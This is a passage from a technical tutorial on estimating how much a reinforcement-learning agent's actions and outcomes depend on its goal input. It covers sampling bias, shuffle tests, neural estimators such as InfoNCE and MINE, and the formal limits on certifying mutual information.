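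The average divergence from the base policy measures how much the agent's behaviour would change if someone replaced its goal input with random goals. Janzing and colleagues regard the conditional mutual information, I(A;G|S), as misleading because it underestimates the goal's influence whenever the state almost fully reveals the goal. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure causal strength, but I(A;G|S) is still the right measure for an observer who wants to know how much the next action will add to what the state already reveals about the goal.

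Redrawing also has a practical problem, because it can produce combinations of state and goal that never occur in ordinary episodes. Janzing and colleagues note that recordings alone cannot show what happens in such cases. An experimenter with a trained policy can try them, but the results may reflect how a neural network reacts to unfamiliar input more than how it uses goals.

### Messages without influence

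Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a clear dependence that did not come from influence. They trained pairs of agents to play a simple game in which each agent chooses an action and two payoff tables that both agents can see determine their rewards. Before acting, the agents send each other a message without penalty. In the smallest games, called 2×2, each agent has two actions and four possible messages. The agents' interests only partly coincide.

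The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs were fixed, but when the researchers drew new payoffs every round, the messages began to carry information about the sender's own next action. In the 2×2 games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202, which is about 0.29 bits out of a possible 1, since the paper's entropies are in nats. Messages chosen at random scored close to zero. Plots of the learned policies also seemed to show one agent clearly signalling its next move, which could easily be taken as evidence that the agents had learned to tell each other their plans.

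To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained agents that received random messages instead of the ones their partners had sent, so the real messages could not affect anything. The mutual information was 0.198, practically the same as when the real messages were delivered.

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers see random messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
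| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The dependence arose because each agent had a single network whose layers fed both an action output and a message output. For the agent to choose good actions, the shared layers had to sort games by the action it was about to take. The message output used the same features, so its messages tended to correlate with the actions even when its weights were random and untrained. When actions and messages had separate networks, the value in the 2×2 games fell to 0.028. In the 4×4 games about a quarter of the original value remained, so Lowe and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the dependence disappeared completely.

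The shared features are a confounder inside the agent. Random payoffs don't remove it, because nobody randomised the messages themselves.

Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. To compute it, they hold one game fixed, feed the receiver every possible message in turn, and calculate how much the receiver's action probabilities depend on the message. As they report it, the measure's minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, or 1.386 in the 2×2 games, rather than zero. The average over 1,000 test games of that size was 1.408, and 89.3% of them came within 2% of the minimum, compared with 99.9% of the 8×8 games. The receivers had little reason to listen because the payoff tables already contained the useful information. A separate network trained to predict an agent's action did about as well without the message as with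 it.

The mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action can be zero even when the message influences the action. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always announces its action truthfully and a partner that always makes the best reply. The best reply to a given message depends on the payoffs, which change from game to game, so over many games the partner's action shows no overall relation to the message. Their causal measure avoids this problem because it is computed within one game at a time.

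They also warn against testing influence by switching the messages off. A neural network may perform badly when its usual input is replaced with zeros, even if that input never contained anything useful. For the same reason, swapping an agent's goal input for another goal from the usual set is a fairer test than blanking it out.

### Rare goals

An intervention can still give a strong influence a low score if it draws goals from their usual distribution. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) gives the example of an agent A that can say u or v but almost always says u, and an agent B that repeats whatever A says. B's reply depends entirely on A's message, but in nearly every exchange both agents say u. If A says u 99% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. In a sample of 100 exchanges, there is more than a one-in-three chance that v never appears, which makes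 the estimate zero.

Lowe and colleagues try every message, including v, but their formula weights each message by how often the sender would use it, so the score stays low. Bouchacourt and Baroni instead draw the substitute messages from a uniform distribution. B then says v half the time, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

One study applied this idea to a game where one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and the pair has to pick the better tool for the fruit. Its measure, the message effect, is the KL divergence between an agent's response to the message it received and its average response to uniformly drawn messages. With communication blocked, the average effect was at most 0.14 in any condition. With communication, it ranged from 1.8 to 5.0 and the agents chose the better tool more often, so the messages did influence the agents in this game.

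Even with a uniform distribution over goals, mutual information can be close to zero when the goal affects behaviour. Suppose an agent receives one of a thousand goals and behaves identically under all but one of them. If the goals are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.01 bits. The channel capacity, which is the maximum over all goal distributions, is 1 bit, reached by supplying the exceptional goal half the time. Capacity is zero only if the agent behaves the same way under every goal, so it shows whether the goal input has any effect, but it indicates little about how often that effect matters.

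Janzing and colleagues treat capacity as a measure of potential influence and mutual information as a measure of the influence that actually occurs. They prefer mutual information, partly because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely appear in the data. This is a serious problem when studying vaccines in people, but a smaller one with a trained policy, because an experimenter can give the policy a rare goal as many times as the estimate requires.

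## How is it calculated for simple agents?

An experimenter who has the trained policy can often calculate its action information directly from the probabilities the policy assigns to each action. Outcomes are harder because their probabilities also depend on the environment. The experimenter usually has to estimate them by running many episodes and counting the outcomes, which tends to overstate how much the agent depends on its goal.

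### Reading the probabilities from the policy

Strouse and colleagues estimate action information by running episodes, each with a goal drawn from p(g). At each state the agent visits, they compute the KL divergence of its action probabilities under that goal from those of the base policy, which averages the action probabilities in that state over every goal. They average this divergence over steps and episodes.

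Suppose two goals are equally likely in some state. The agent goes left with probability 0.9 under the first goal and 0.2 under the second, and otherwise goes right. The base policy goes left with probability 0.55, and the two divergences are

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.42 bits

0.2 log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.37 bits

The average is about 0.40 bits. This equals the drop in the action's entropy, from 0.993 bits when the goal is unknown to an average of 0.595 bits when it is known.

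A shortcut uses only the action the agent took. Under the first goal, a step to the left counts as log₂(0.9/0.55), or 0.71 bits, and a step to the right as −2.17 bits. The long-run average is the same, but the values for single steps are much noisier. Strouse and colleagues compute the full divergence, and note that an earlier training method used the shortcut. The shortcut is useful when there are too many actions to sum over.

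With the full calculation, an agent that ignores its goal input scores exactly zero, however few episodes it runs. For other agents, the only sampling error comes from which states they happened to visit. The result depends on whether the base policy weights goals by p(g) or by p(g|s) (see the previous section).

If the goals are coordinates or written instructions, there are too many to try, so the base policy has to be approximated. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) face a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, where they deal with the information between states and actions. They train a model to predict the agent's actions without seeing the state, and note that the average log-ratio between the policy and this model is an upper bound on the mutual information. The same reasoning applies to goals, since any error in the base policy raises the estimate.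 In the example above, using a base policy of 50% left instead of 55% raises the estimate only from 0.397 to 0.405 bits. But with the same 50% guess, the estimate for an agent that always goes left, whatever its goal, would be 1 bit, when the true mutual information is zero.

### Counting goals and outcomes

When only goals and outcomes are available, the experimenter makes a table with a row for each goal and a column for each outcome, and counts the episodes in each cell. Replacing the probabilities in the definition with these observed frequencies gives the plug-in estimate:

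Î(G;O) = Σ (n(g,o) / N) log₂( N n(g,o) / (n(g) n(o)) )

Here n(g,o) is the number of episodes with goal g and outcome o, n(g) and n(o) are the row and column totals, and N is the number of episodes.

This estimate is usually too high. Suppose the experimenter runs only one episode for each goal. Every goal then has one outcome in the table, so the goal seems to determine the outcome, even if the agent acted at random. Running more episodes per goal shrinks the error but doesn't eliminate it, because some outcomes will still turn up slightly more often under some goals by chance, and the formula counts these chance differences as dependence. Errors in the other direction can't cancel them, because the estimate is never below zero.

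Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from a known result about entropy. With k possible values and N samples, the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats. Mutual information is H(G) + H(O) − H(G,O), and the last term has by far the most possible values, |G| × |O|. Subtracting an entropy that is too low makes the result too high, and the three errors combine to

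bias ≈ (|G| − 1)(|O| − 1) / 2N nats

With 20 goals, 20 outcomes and 1,000 episodes, the formula gives 361/2,000, or 0.18 nats, so an agent that ignores its goal appears to depend on it by about 0.26 bits. The formula is the first term of a series, and Lorenz, Engel and colleagues note in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (2026) that the later terms are all positive. For an agent that picks evenly among the 20 outcomes, the exact average is about 0.29 bits.

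Bâ recommends correcting the estimate by subtracting the bias for samples of up to 200, and considers either the corrected or uncorrected estimate acceptable from 500. Those thresholds come from simulations with small tables and don't apply to large ones. They are doubtful even for Bâ's main example, a simulated insurance portfolio with three age groups and four sizes of claim. The true mutual information there is 0.0097 nats. The bias is 0.03 nats with 100 drivers, three times the true value, and still 0.006 nats with 500.

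Subtracting the full amount can also be wrong for a good agent. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) points out that the factor (|G| − 1)(|O| − 1) is right only if every combination of goal and outcome occurs in the data. An agent that always reaches its goal fills 20 of the 400 cells. Its true score is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and its plug-in estimate is on average about 0.01 bits too low. Subtracting 0.26 bits would make the estimate about 0.27 bits too low.

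The correction fails when there are too few samples for the number of cells. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measured how much the internal on-off pattern of a neural network reveals about the class of its input. When there were fewer than 0.05 distinct patterns per sample, the first-order correction averaged 0.11 bits. Above 0.3 patterns per sample, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed the average estimate down to −1.15 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. The uncorrected estimates varied less between training runs in the second group (0.025 bits) than in the first (0.148 bits), because nearly all of them had been pushed up towards the maximum. An experimenter who records an agent's outcomes very finely can have the same problem, and consistent results across repeated runs do not rule it out.

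### Shuffling the goals

Shuffling the goals is a more direct way to find the score an agent would get if it ignored its goal. The experimenter randomly reassigns the recorded goals among the episodes, changing nothing else, and recalculates the estimate. This keeps the number of episodes and the frequency of each goal and outcome the same, but removes any connection between goals and outcomes. The average over many shuffles is the baseline.

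The same shuffles provide a significance test. If the experimenter drew the goals at random and the agent ignored them, the real assignment of goals to episodes is equivalent to one more shuffle, so its score should be typical of the shuffled scores. With 999 shuffles, a real score higher than every shuffled score has a p-value of 0.001.

The p-value should be the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. The software library *infomeasure-rs* (2026) instead counts only shuffles that score strictly higher, which leaves out ties. For an agent that always enters room 1, the real score and every shuffled score are zero, so the library's definition gives a p-value of 0. That looks like the strongest possible evidence that the agent uses its goal. Including ties gives the correct p-value of 1.

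Independence can also be tested without shuffling. If goal and outcome are independent, 2N times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (|G| − 1)(|O| − 1) degrees of freedom. Bâ points out that the mean of this distribution already includes the bias, so correcting the estimate first would not change the result. However, the approximation is poor when cells hold few episodes. In the example with 20 goals and 1,000 episodes, any estimate above 0.293 bits counts as significant at the 5% level. An agent that picks evenly among the outcomes scores 0.294 bits on average, so about half of such agents would be wrongly classified as goal-dependent.

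The experimenter has to shuffle whole episodes, not single steps. An agent that walks into a room and waits there for 90 steps produces 90 records, but they all reflect one choice. Shuffling the steps separately would treat them as 90 independent pieces of evidence. *INTENSE* (2026), which compares the activity of neurons with an animal's behaviour, warns that simple shuffling of such data makes the baseline unrealistically low. It instead shifts one recording in time relative to the other. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) shuffles long blocks of data, and for an agent with one goal per episode, the natural block is the episode.

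Shuffling goals across all episodes tests whether the agent ignores its goal everywhere. To test whether the agent ignores its goal in one state, the experimenter exchanges goals only between episodes that visited that state. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* (2011) describes this kind of restricted shuffle, usually with 500 to 5,000 repetitions.

Some researchers also subtract the shuffled baseline from the estimate. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* subtracts the average of 500 shuffles. Lorenz and colleagues tested the method on simulated neurons and found that it worked well with more than four samples per cell of the table, or more than 1,600 episodes for 20 goals and 20 outcomes. It still slightly underestimated the information, because shuffled data have a larger bias than data with a real dependence. The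 underestimate is again worst for an agent that always reaches its goal, since its original estimate has almost no bias.

A confidence interval shows how precise the score is, which a baseline doesn't. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals that hold for any sample size and any distribution. Its first example is equivalent to an agent with two equally likely goals that enters the wrong room 10% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. Even with 100,000 samples, the simplest interval runs from 0.38 to 0.69 bits. A refined version runs from 0.516 to 0.551 bits.

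### Continuous goals and actions

Suppose a robot receives a target position as a real number and turns its wheel by exactly one thousandth of a degree for each metre. The wheel hardly moves, but someone with perfect instruments could read the target from its angle to any number of decimal places. The mutual information is therefore infinite, and it would still be infinite if the wheel turned ten degrees per metre, because the measure depends on whether different goals lead to distinguishable actions, not on how different the actions are.

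*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes the same problem inside neural networks. In a network with no randomness and strictly increasing unit responses, the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if it is discrete. Giving the robot a finite list of targets therefore doesn't help much, because with 1,000 equally likely targets the mutual information is 9.97 bits however little the wheel turns.

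Noise makes the value finite. Suppose the goal has a normal distribution and the action is proportional to the goal, plus independent Gaussian noise. A normal variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²), in the version of entropy used for continuous variables. Subtracting the entropy of the action with the goal known from its entropy with the goal unknown gives

I(A;G) = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

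The signal variance is the variance in the action that comes from the goal. If signal and noise both have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the mutual information is 0.5 bits. Reducing the noise to 0.1 degrees raises it to 3.33 bits, and reducing the noise to 0.01 degrees raises it to 6.64 bits.

Many training methods add noise to an agent's actions so that it explores, and experimenters often switch this noise off for testing. The mutual information can then go from half a bit to infinity, even though the agent responds to its goal exactly as before. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) adds a little Gaussian noise to simulated control tasks to keep the values finite. The absolute values then depend on an arbitrary amount of noise, but comparisons between states can still be valid. *C-STEP* (2026) shows for a related measure that noise which is small compared with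 the signal contributes the same term in every state, so it doesn't affect which states score highest.

The alternative is to divide the continuous range into bins and count. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the action equals the goal, 10 bins give 3.32 bits and 1,000 bins give 9.97 bits. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) gives the general limit as the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the number of bins in each. Wide bins can hide a dependence completely. If all the robot's wheel angles fall into one bin, the estimate is zero, although the true value is infinite.

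Narrow bins bring back the problem of empty cells. A robot arm with seven joints and 10 bins per joint has ten million possible cells, far more than anyone could fill with episodes. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* compared binned estimates with its own measure across 15 networks trained on images of handwritten digits. The correlation between the bias-corrected estimates and that measure was 0.69 with 8 bins per unit but −0.89 with 30, so at 30 bins the networks with higher binned estimates tended to score lower on the paper's measure.

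Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins by adjusting to how densely the data are packed. *JIDT* (2014), a software toolkit, describes one of them as the best general choice for continuous data. That method can fail when many data points are identical. In five of the networks in the ReLU study, 23% to 78% of the inputs produced identical internal values. The nearest-neighbour estimate for these networks dropped to zero or close to it, while two other methods found 0.2 to 0.9 bits. An agent that often ends up pressed against the same wall could cause the same failure.

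### What to report with the number

For the agent that enters the correct one of four rooms 70% of the time, a usable report might be: "The mutual information between the goal room and the room entered at the end of the episode was 0.64 bits, without conditioning on the state. We drew the four goals with equal probability and ran 1,000 episodes with exploration noise on. With shuffled goals, the average was 0.007 bits."

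The goal distribution sets the maximum score, which is 2 bits here. The number of episodes and the shuffled average show how much of the score could be due to limited sampling. If the goals or actions are continuous, the report should also include the size of the noise or the width of the bins. For action information, it should note that the score is conditional on the state, and specify how the base policy weights the goals and whether the score is an average per step or a total for the episode.

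## How far can estimates for complex behaviour be trusted?

When an agent's behaviour is a video, a long trajectory or a page of text, experimenters usually train a neural network to estimate how much the behaviour depends on the goal. The estimate depends on the quality of that network as well as on the agent.

Counting fails in these cases because no behaviour occurs twice. An agent with four possible actions can produce 4¹⁰⁰ different sequences in 100 steps, which is more than 10⁶⁰. If it acts at random, 1,000 episodes will almost certainly all be different. Each behaviour then seems to determine its goal, so the plug-in estimate equals the full entropy of the recorded goals. Shuffling the goals would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the estimate would be the same after every shuffle. An agent that always reached its goal by a slightly different path would also get this maximum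 estimate, both before and after shuffling.

Grouping similar behaviours into bins again leaves cells empty. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even a small greyscale image has hundreds of variables, one for each pixel.

### Guessing the goal from the behaviour

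Calculating H(G|X) requires the posterior p(g|x), the true probability of each goal given the behaviour, which is unknown for complex behaviour. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), replace it with a guess, q(g|x), which can come from any classifier that assigns each goal a probability based on the behaviour.

To see what this costs, start from the definition, with E for the average over episodes:

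I(G;X) = H(G) + E[log₂ p(g|x)]

Multiplying and dividing by q(g|x) inside the logarithm gives

I(G;X) = H(G) + E[log₂ q(g|x)] + E[log₂ (p(g|x) / q(g|x))]

The last term is the KL divergence of the guessed posterior from the true one, averaged over behaviours. It is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total:

I(G;X) ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(g|x)]

This is the variational lower bound. It falls short of the true value by exactly the term left out, and equals the true value only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. Standard classifier training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −E[log q(g|x)], so lowering this loss also tightens the bound.

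The agent that enters the correct one of four rooms 70% of the time has a true score of 0.64 bits. Three classifiers that see which room it enters could give three different estimates:

| Classifier | Probability for the room entered | Probability for each other room | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Too cautious | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Overconfident | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

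All three have the same best guess and are right 70% of the time. The overconfident one loses its whole score because the scoring heavily penalises the 30% of episodes in which it gave the true goal a probability of only 1%.

Barber and Agakov had the same problem when they simulated a phone network in which several users each send one bit to a base station at the same time, so the entropy of the messages equals the number of users. On the same network, a simple decoder gave a lower estimate than one they had optimised. They also left a few negative results out of their plot.

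A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent makes little use of its goal or that the classifier is weak. One check is to run the same classifier on a scripted agent whose dependence on its goal is known. If the classifier misses much of that dependence, it is probably missing some in the trained agent too. Even if it detects the scripted agent's dependence, it may still miss some in the trained agent, whose behaviour may reflect the goal in less obvious ways.

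The inequality holds for the average over all the episodes the agent could produce, not for the ones used to train the classifier. If the classifier memorised its training episodes, the bound computed on them would equal H(G), whatever the agent did. The experimenter therefore has to compute the bound on episodes that weren't used for training.

### Picking the goal from K candidates

An ordinary classifier needs an output for every possible goal, which is impractical when the goals are images or sentences. InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, turns the task into a multiple-choice question. The experimenter takes a recorded behaviour and K candidate goals: the one the agent actually had, and K − 1 others drawn at random. A neural network called a critic scores how well each candidate fits the behaviour, and the scores are converted into probabilities that add up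 to 1. The estimate is

log₂ K + E[log₂ (probability given to the true goal)]

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that this estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, the estimate also can't exceed log₂ K, where K is the number of candidates. With 64 candidates the limit is 6 bits, however large the true value. An agent that perfectly followed a million equally likely instructions would have a true value of about 20 bits, and the estimate could not reach that with fewer than about a million candidates.

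The ceiling doesn't matter if the true value is well below it. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), a study of physical systems, sets the problem aside because the information there is at most a few bits. The ceiling is also not a problem for an agent tested on a dozen goals, because the information is again at most a few bits.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that InfoNCE also gives an underestimate when the true value is no higher than its ceiling. For example, the agent that always enters the goal room has a true score of 2 bits. With K = 4, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the three random candidates is the same room as the true goal, and even a perfect critic can't tell the duplicates apart. The estimate is therefore 1.32 bits,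 rising to 1.97 with 64 candidates. The paper gives stricter limits of 1.19 and 1.93 bits for a true value of 2 bits. This agent's estimates exceed those limits, so the paper's formula is slightly too pessimistic, but it is right that InfoNCE never quite reaches the true value with a finite number of candidates, unless that value is zero.

InfoNCE does not fix the scale of the critic's scores. One remedy is to add an extra option, "none of these", for sets in which every candidate is random. This fixes the scale, so the experimenter can average the scores directly to estimate the mutual information. In tests, this gave much more accurate estimates, but they are no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds.

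Random candidates can also make the question too easy. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, found that networks trained this way often capture only a few of the factors that vary. In video, for example, recognising one or two objects may be enough to pick the true next frame out of a random set. Suppose an agent is told to put the red cup on the top shelf in the kitchen. If few of the other candidates mention a kitchen, the critic can do well using only the room the agent went to, and may never learn whether the colour or the shelf affected the agent's behaviour. Candidates that differ only in the shelf would test whether the shelf did, but the result would measure only the information about the shelf.

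### MINE, nearest neighbours and diffusion models

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, also trains a critic, T, on real pairs of goal and behaviour and on mismatched pairs from different episodes. Its estimate, in nats, is

E[T] over real pairs − ln E[exp(T)] over mismatched pairs

This has no ceiling at log K, but the second term is an average of exponentials, and a few very rare pairs can dominate it. If the sample misses them, the estimate is too high. Poole and colleagues showed that MINE's estimates from finite samples are neither upper nor lower bounds, and found that estimates from methods of this kind vary widely from batch to batch. A variant called SMILE limits the critic's scores to keep the exponentials from growing too large. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE greatly overestimated a true value of 8 bits when trained on plenty of data.

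Nearest-neighbour methods need no neural network, but they typically fail on high-dimensional data such as raw images.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data. An estimator called MINDE compares how such a model removes noise from a behaviour when it is given the goal and when it isn't. The more the goal changes the result, the higher the estimate. Foresti and colleagues found that MINDE handles large amounts of information better than MINE or InfoNCE, but needs many samples and tends to overestimate when it has too few. It is also sensitive to how the data are expressed. In one test with a true value of 185 bits, it estimated about 144 bits from normally distributed variables but only 72 bits from uniformly distributed ones, although the two versions differ only by a one-to-one relabelling.

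### A limit on guarantees

Some of these failures might seem to call for a better algorithm, but McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that one kind of guarantee is out of reach for any algorithm. Suppose a method takes N independent samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples came from. Then, for N of at least 50 and any distribution, the number it returns is at most

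2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For 1,000 episodes the limit is about 27 bits, and for a million it is 47. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion.

The proof relies on the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the goal. If the goals are so varied that almost none occurs twice in N episodes, you can't tell from the sample whether there are astronomically many possible goals or only some multiple of N². In the second case the entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is at most about 2 log N plus a constant. A method that has to be right in both cases can't give an estimate above that limit.

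The theorem covers only high-confidence lower bounds that have to hold for every distribution. It doesn't rule out accurate estimates without a guarantee, or guarantees that rely on assumptions about the data. It also hardly matters for short lists of goals, since the mutual information can't exceed 10 bits with 1,000 equally likely goals.

An experimenter who draws the goals can escape the worst of it even when the goals are rich, because H(G) is then known exactly. Only H(G|X) remains, and a lower bound on the mutual information needs an upper bound on that. The classifier's loss on fresh episodes provides one. McAllester and Stratos show that if the loss on any one episode lies between 0 and F, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the measured average is within

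F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of its true value. This margin shrinks with the square root of N, however large the entropy.

Suppose an instruction tells the agent whether to move each of 100 objects, and a coin flip decides each one, so H(G) is exactly 100 bits. A classifier watches the agent and guesses the instruction object by object, never giving either answer a probability below 1%, so F is 664 bits. If its average loss over 10,000 fresh episodes is 10 bits, the margin at 95% confidence is 9 bits, and the experimenter can conclude that the mutual information is at least 100 − 10 − 9 = 81 bits. This bound can exceed the theorem's limit of 34 bits for 10,000 samples because it is guaranteed only for this goal distribution.

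Knowing H(G) doesn't help with the other weakness, which is that a better classifier might always find more information about the goal. McAllester and Stratos remark that nobody can rule out a superintelligent model that predicts far better than any existing one. An upper bound on how much an agent's behaviour depends on its goal would require ruling out such a model, so a low classifier score can't establish that the behaviour carries little information about the goal.

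If the instructions come from real users, H(G) is unknown too. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating both entropies with predictive models and subtracting. Both estimates tend to be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low, but it can be accurate in practice. In a simulation with a true value of 26.6 bits and batches of 128 samples, this method gave 26.5 bits, while MINE gave 13.5 and InfoNCE stayed just under its ceiling of 7. They tuned every method using the true value, so these results overstate how well each would do without it. For text, they estimated 55 bits of mutual information between English sentences and their German translations, and −2.6 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero.

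### Which estimator to use

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues benchmarked these families of estimators on data with known mutual information and found that no method was the most accurate in every case. With one to three variables on each side, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE, especially when mutual information was high, and needed far less computation. MINE and InfoNCE stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples, but only when mutual information was low. Diffusion models gave the closest estimates when there were many variables and mutual information was high.

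They also built pairs of images that shared a known amount of information, such as two pictures from the same class. The table gives each estimate's error in bits.

| Data | True value | Nearest neighbour | MINE | InfoNCE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, same class | 3.3 | Did not finish | 0.58 | Did not finish | 0.74 |
| Handwritten digits, related brightness | 7.2 | Did not finish | 3.3 | Did not finish | 1.3 |
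| Photographs compressed to 16 numbers, same class | 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Photographs compressed to 512 numbers, same class | 3.3 | Did not finish | 0.03 | 0.04 | Unstable |

Compressing the data made more difference than the choice of estimator. The neural methods failed completely on the raw photographs, but MINE and InfoNCE were almost perfect once another network had reduced each photograph to a short list of features. The choice of estimator still mattered after compression, since a second nearest-neighbour method returned zero for every set of photographs compressed to 16 numbers, whatever the true value.

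The data-processing inequality implies that a lower bound computed from compressed behaviour also holds for the full behaviour. For example, one might record only where a robot's hand ended up instead of the whole video. But the summary may leave out the part of the behaviour that depends on the goal.

High mutual information is hard to estimate even in very simple cases. Suppose a robot's target and the position it reaches are both normally distributed numbers. Their mutual information is 4.5 bits if their correlation is 0.999, and 6.1 bits if it is 0.9999, so an error of 0.0009 in the correlation can change the result by more than 1.5 bits. Foresti and colleagues show that this sensitivity grows exponentially with the mutual information.

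Abdelaleem and colleagues aim to make neural estimates reliable for high-dimensional data, and to detect when they aren't. Their method requires that the dependence between the two variables can be described with only a few numbers, however many numbers the data contain. A robot whose movements depend on its goal only through the target's position would meet this condition, but an agent that follows long instructions might not if every detail affects a different part of its behaviour.

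The procedure has three main checks:

- During training, they track the estimate on separate test data and stop where it peaks, since a later fall means that the critic has begun to memorise. They then report the estimate from the training data at that point, so the result isn't a guaranteed lower bound.
- They let the critic summarise each variable in more and more numbers until the estimate stops rising.
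- They split the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the information from each part. If the average changes in a straight line with the number of parts, they extend the line to estimate what unlimited data would give. If it curves, they report that the estimate has failed.

In simulations with 500 variables on each side and a true value of 4 bits, the procedure came very close to the true value with only 256 samples when ten hidden factors carried the dependence. With 100 factors, it recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 500 factors, that many samples were far too few. On pairs of noisy images of the same handwritten digit, where the true value is 3.3 bits, the procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from about 16,000 pairs.

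An estimate that passes the straight-line check may still be unreliable if the critic network is too limited or its training is unstable, as Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge.

### Difficulties particular to agents

These benchmarks use independent samples from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's policy keeps changing during training. A classifier trained on earlier behaviour may predict the goal poorly from current behaviour. Its bound is still valid when computed on fresh episodes from the current policy, but it may be very loose. The score can therefore fall because the agent has changed how it follows the goal, even if it follows the goal as closely as before.

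Pooling episodes from different stages of training causes a related problem. Suppose an agent first goes left for goal 1 and right for goal 2, and later does the opposite. This can easily happen when the goal input is an arbitrary label. The mutual information is 1 bit at each stage, but zero in the pooled record. The simplest solution is to freeze the policy, collect new episodes, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest.

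As with shuffling, the unit is the whole episode, because steps within an episode are not independent. N in the theorem and in the margin of error above therefore counts episodes, and each episode must go entirely into either the training data or the test data. If neighbouring frames of the same video are in both, the classifier can recognise the episode by an irrelevant detail, such as the position of a chair, and recall its goal. An agent that ignored its goal could then get the maximum score.

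Action information is harder still, because it depends on the state:

I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A)

An experimenter who draws the goals knows H(G), but usually not H(G|S), because later states already reveal part of the goal. Estimating H(G|S) requires a second classifier that sees only the state. The mutual information estimate is then the difference between two upper bounds, so it can be too high or too low. For example, if the second classifier misses what the state reveals about the goal, the estimate may count that information as coming from the action.

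In a small grid, the experimenter can wait until the agent has visited each square under many goals. If the states are camera images, the same one may never occur twice. Each state is then recorded under only one goal, and the data don't show what the agent would have done there under another. This matters less at the start of an episode, because H(G|S) equals H(G) if the starting state doesn't depend on the goal.

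For later states, access to the policy itself helps, because the experimenter can try many goals in one recorded state. Poole and colleagues give two bounds on mutual information for this situation that don't need a trained critic. The experimenter draws K goals, picks an action using the policy's probabilities under the first goal, and divides that action's probability under the first goal by its average probability under all K. The average logarithm of this ratio is a lower bound. Leaving the first goal out of the average in the denominator gives an upper bound.

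In the earlier example with two equally likely goals, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other, and the true value is 0.40 bits. Two draws give bounds of 0.20 and 0.90 bits, and ten draws narrow them to 0.36 and 0.44. The lower bound still can't exceed log₂ K for K draws, and the upper bound becomes infinite if an action taken under one goal could be impossible under all the other goals drawn. Because the experimenter redraws the goals from p(g), the bounds apply to how much the action depends on a redrawn goal, not to I(A;G|S=s).

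## What do agents learn when they are trained to maximise it?

Mutual information can also serve as the reward. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent trains without a task. At the start of each episode it receives an arbitrary label, such as a number from 1 to 20, and is rewarded for behaviour from which the label can be inferred. The label, written Z, takes the place of the goal input G, and a skill is the behaviour the policy learns to produce for one value of Z. Researchers hope that some of these skills will be useful for later tasks.

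### From empowerment to skills

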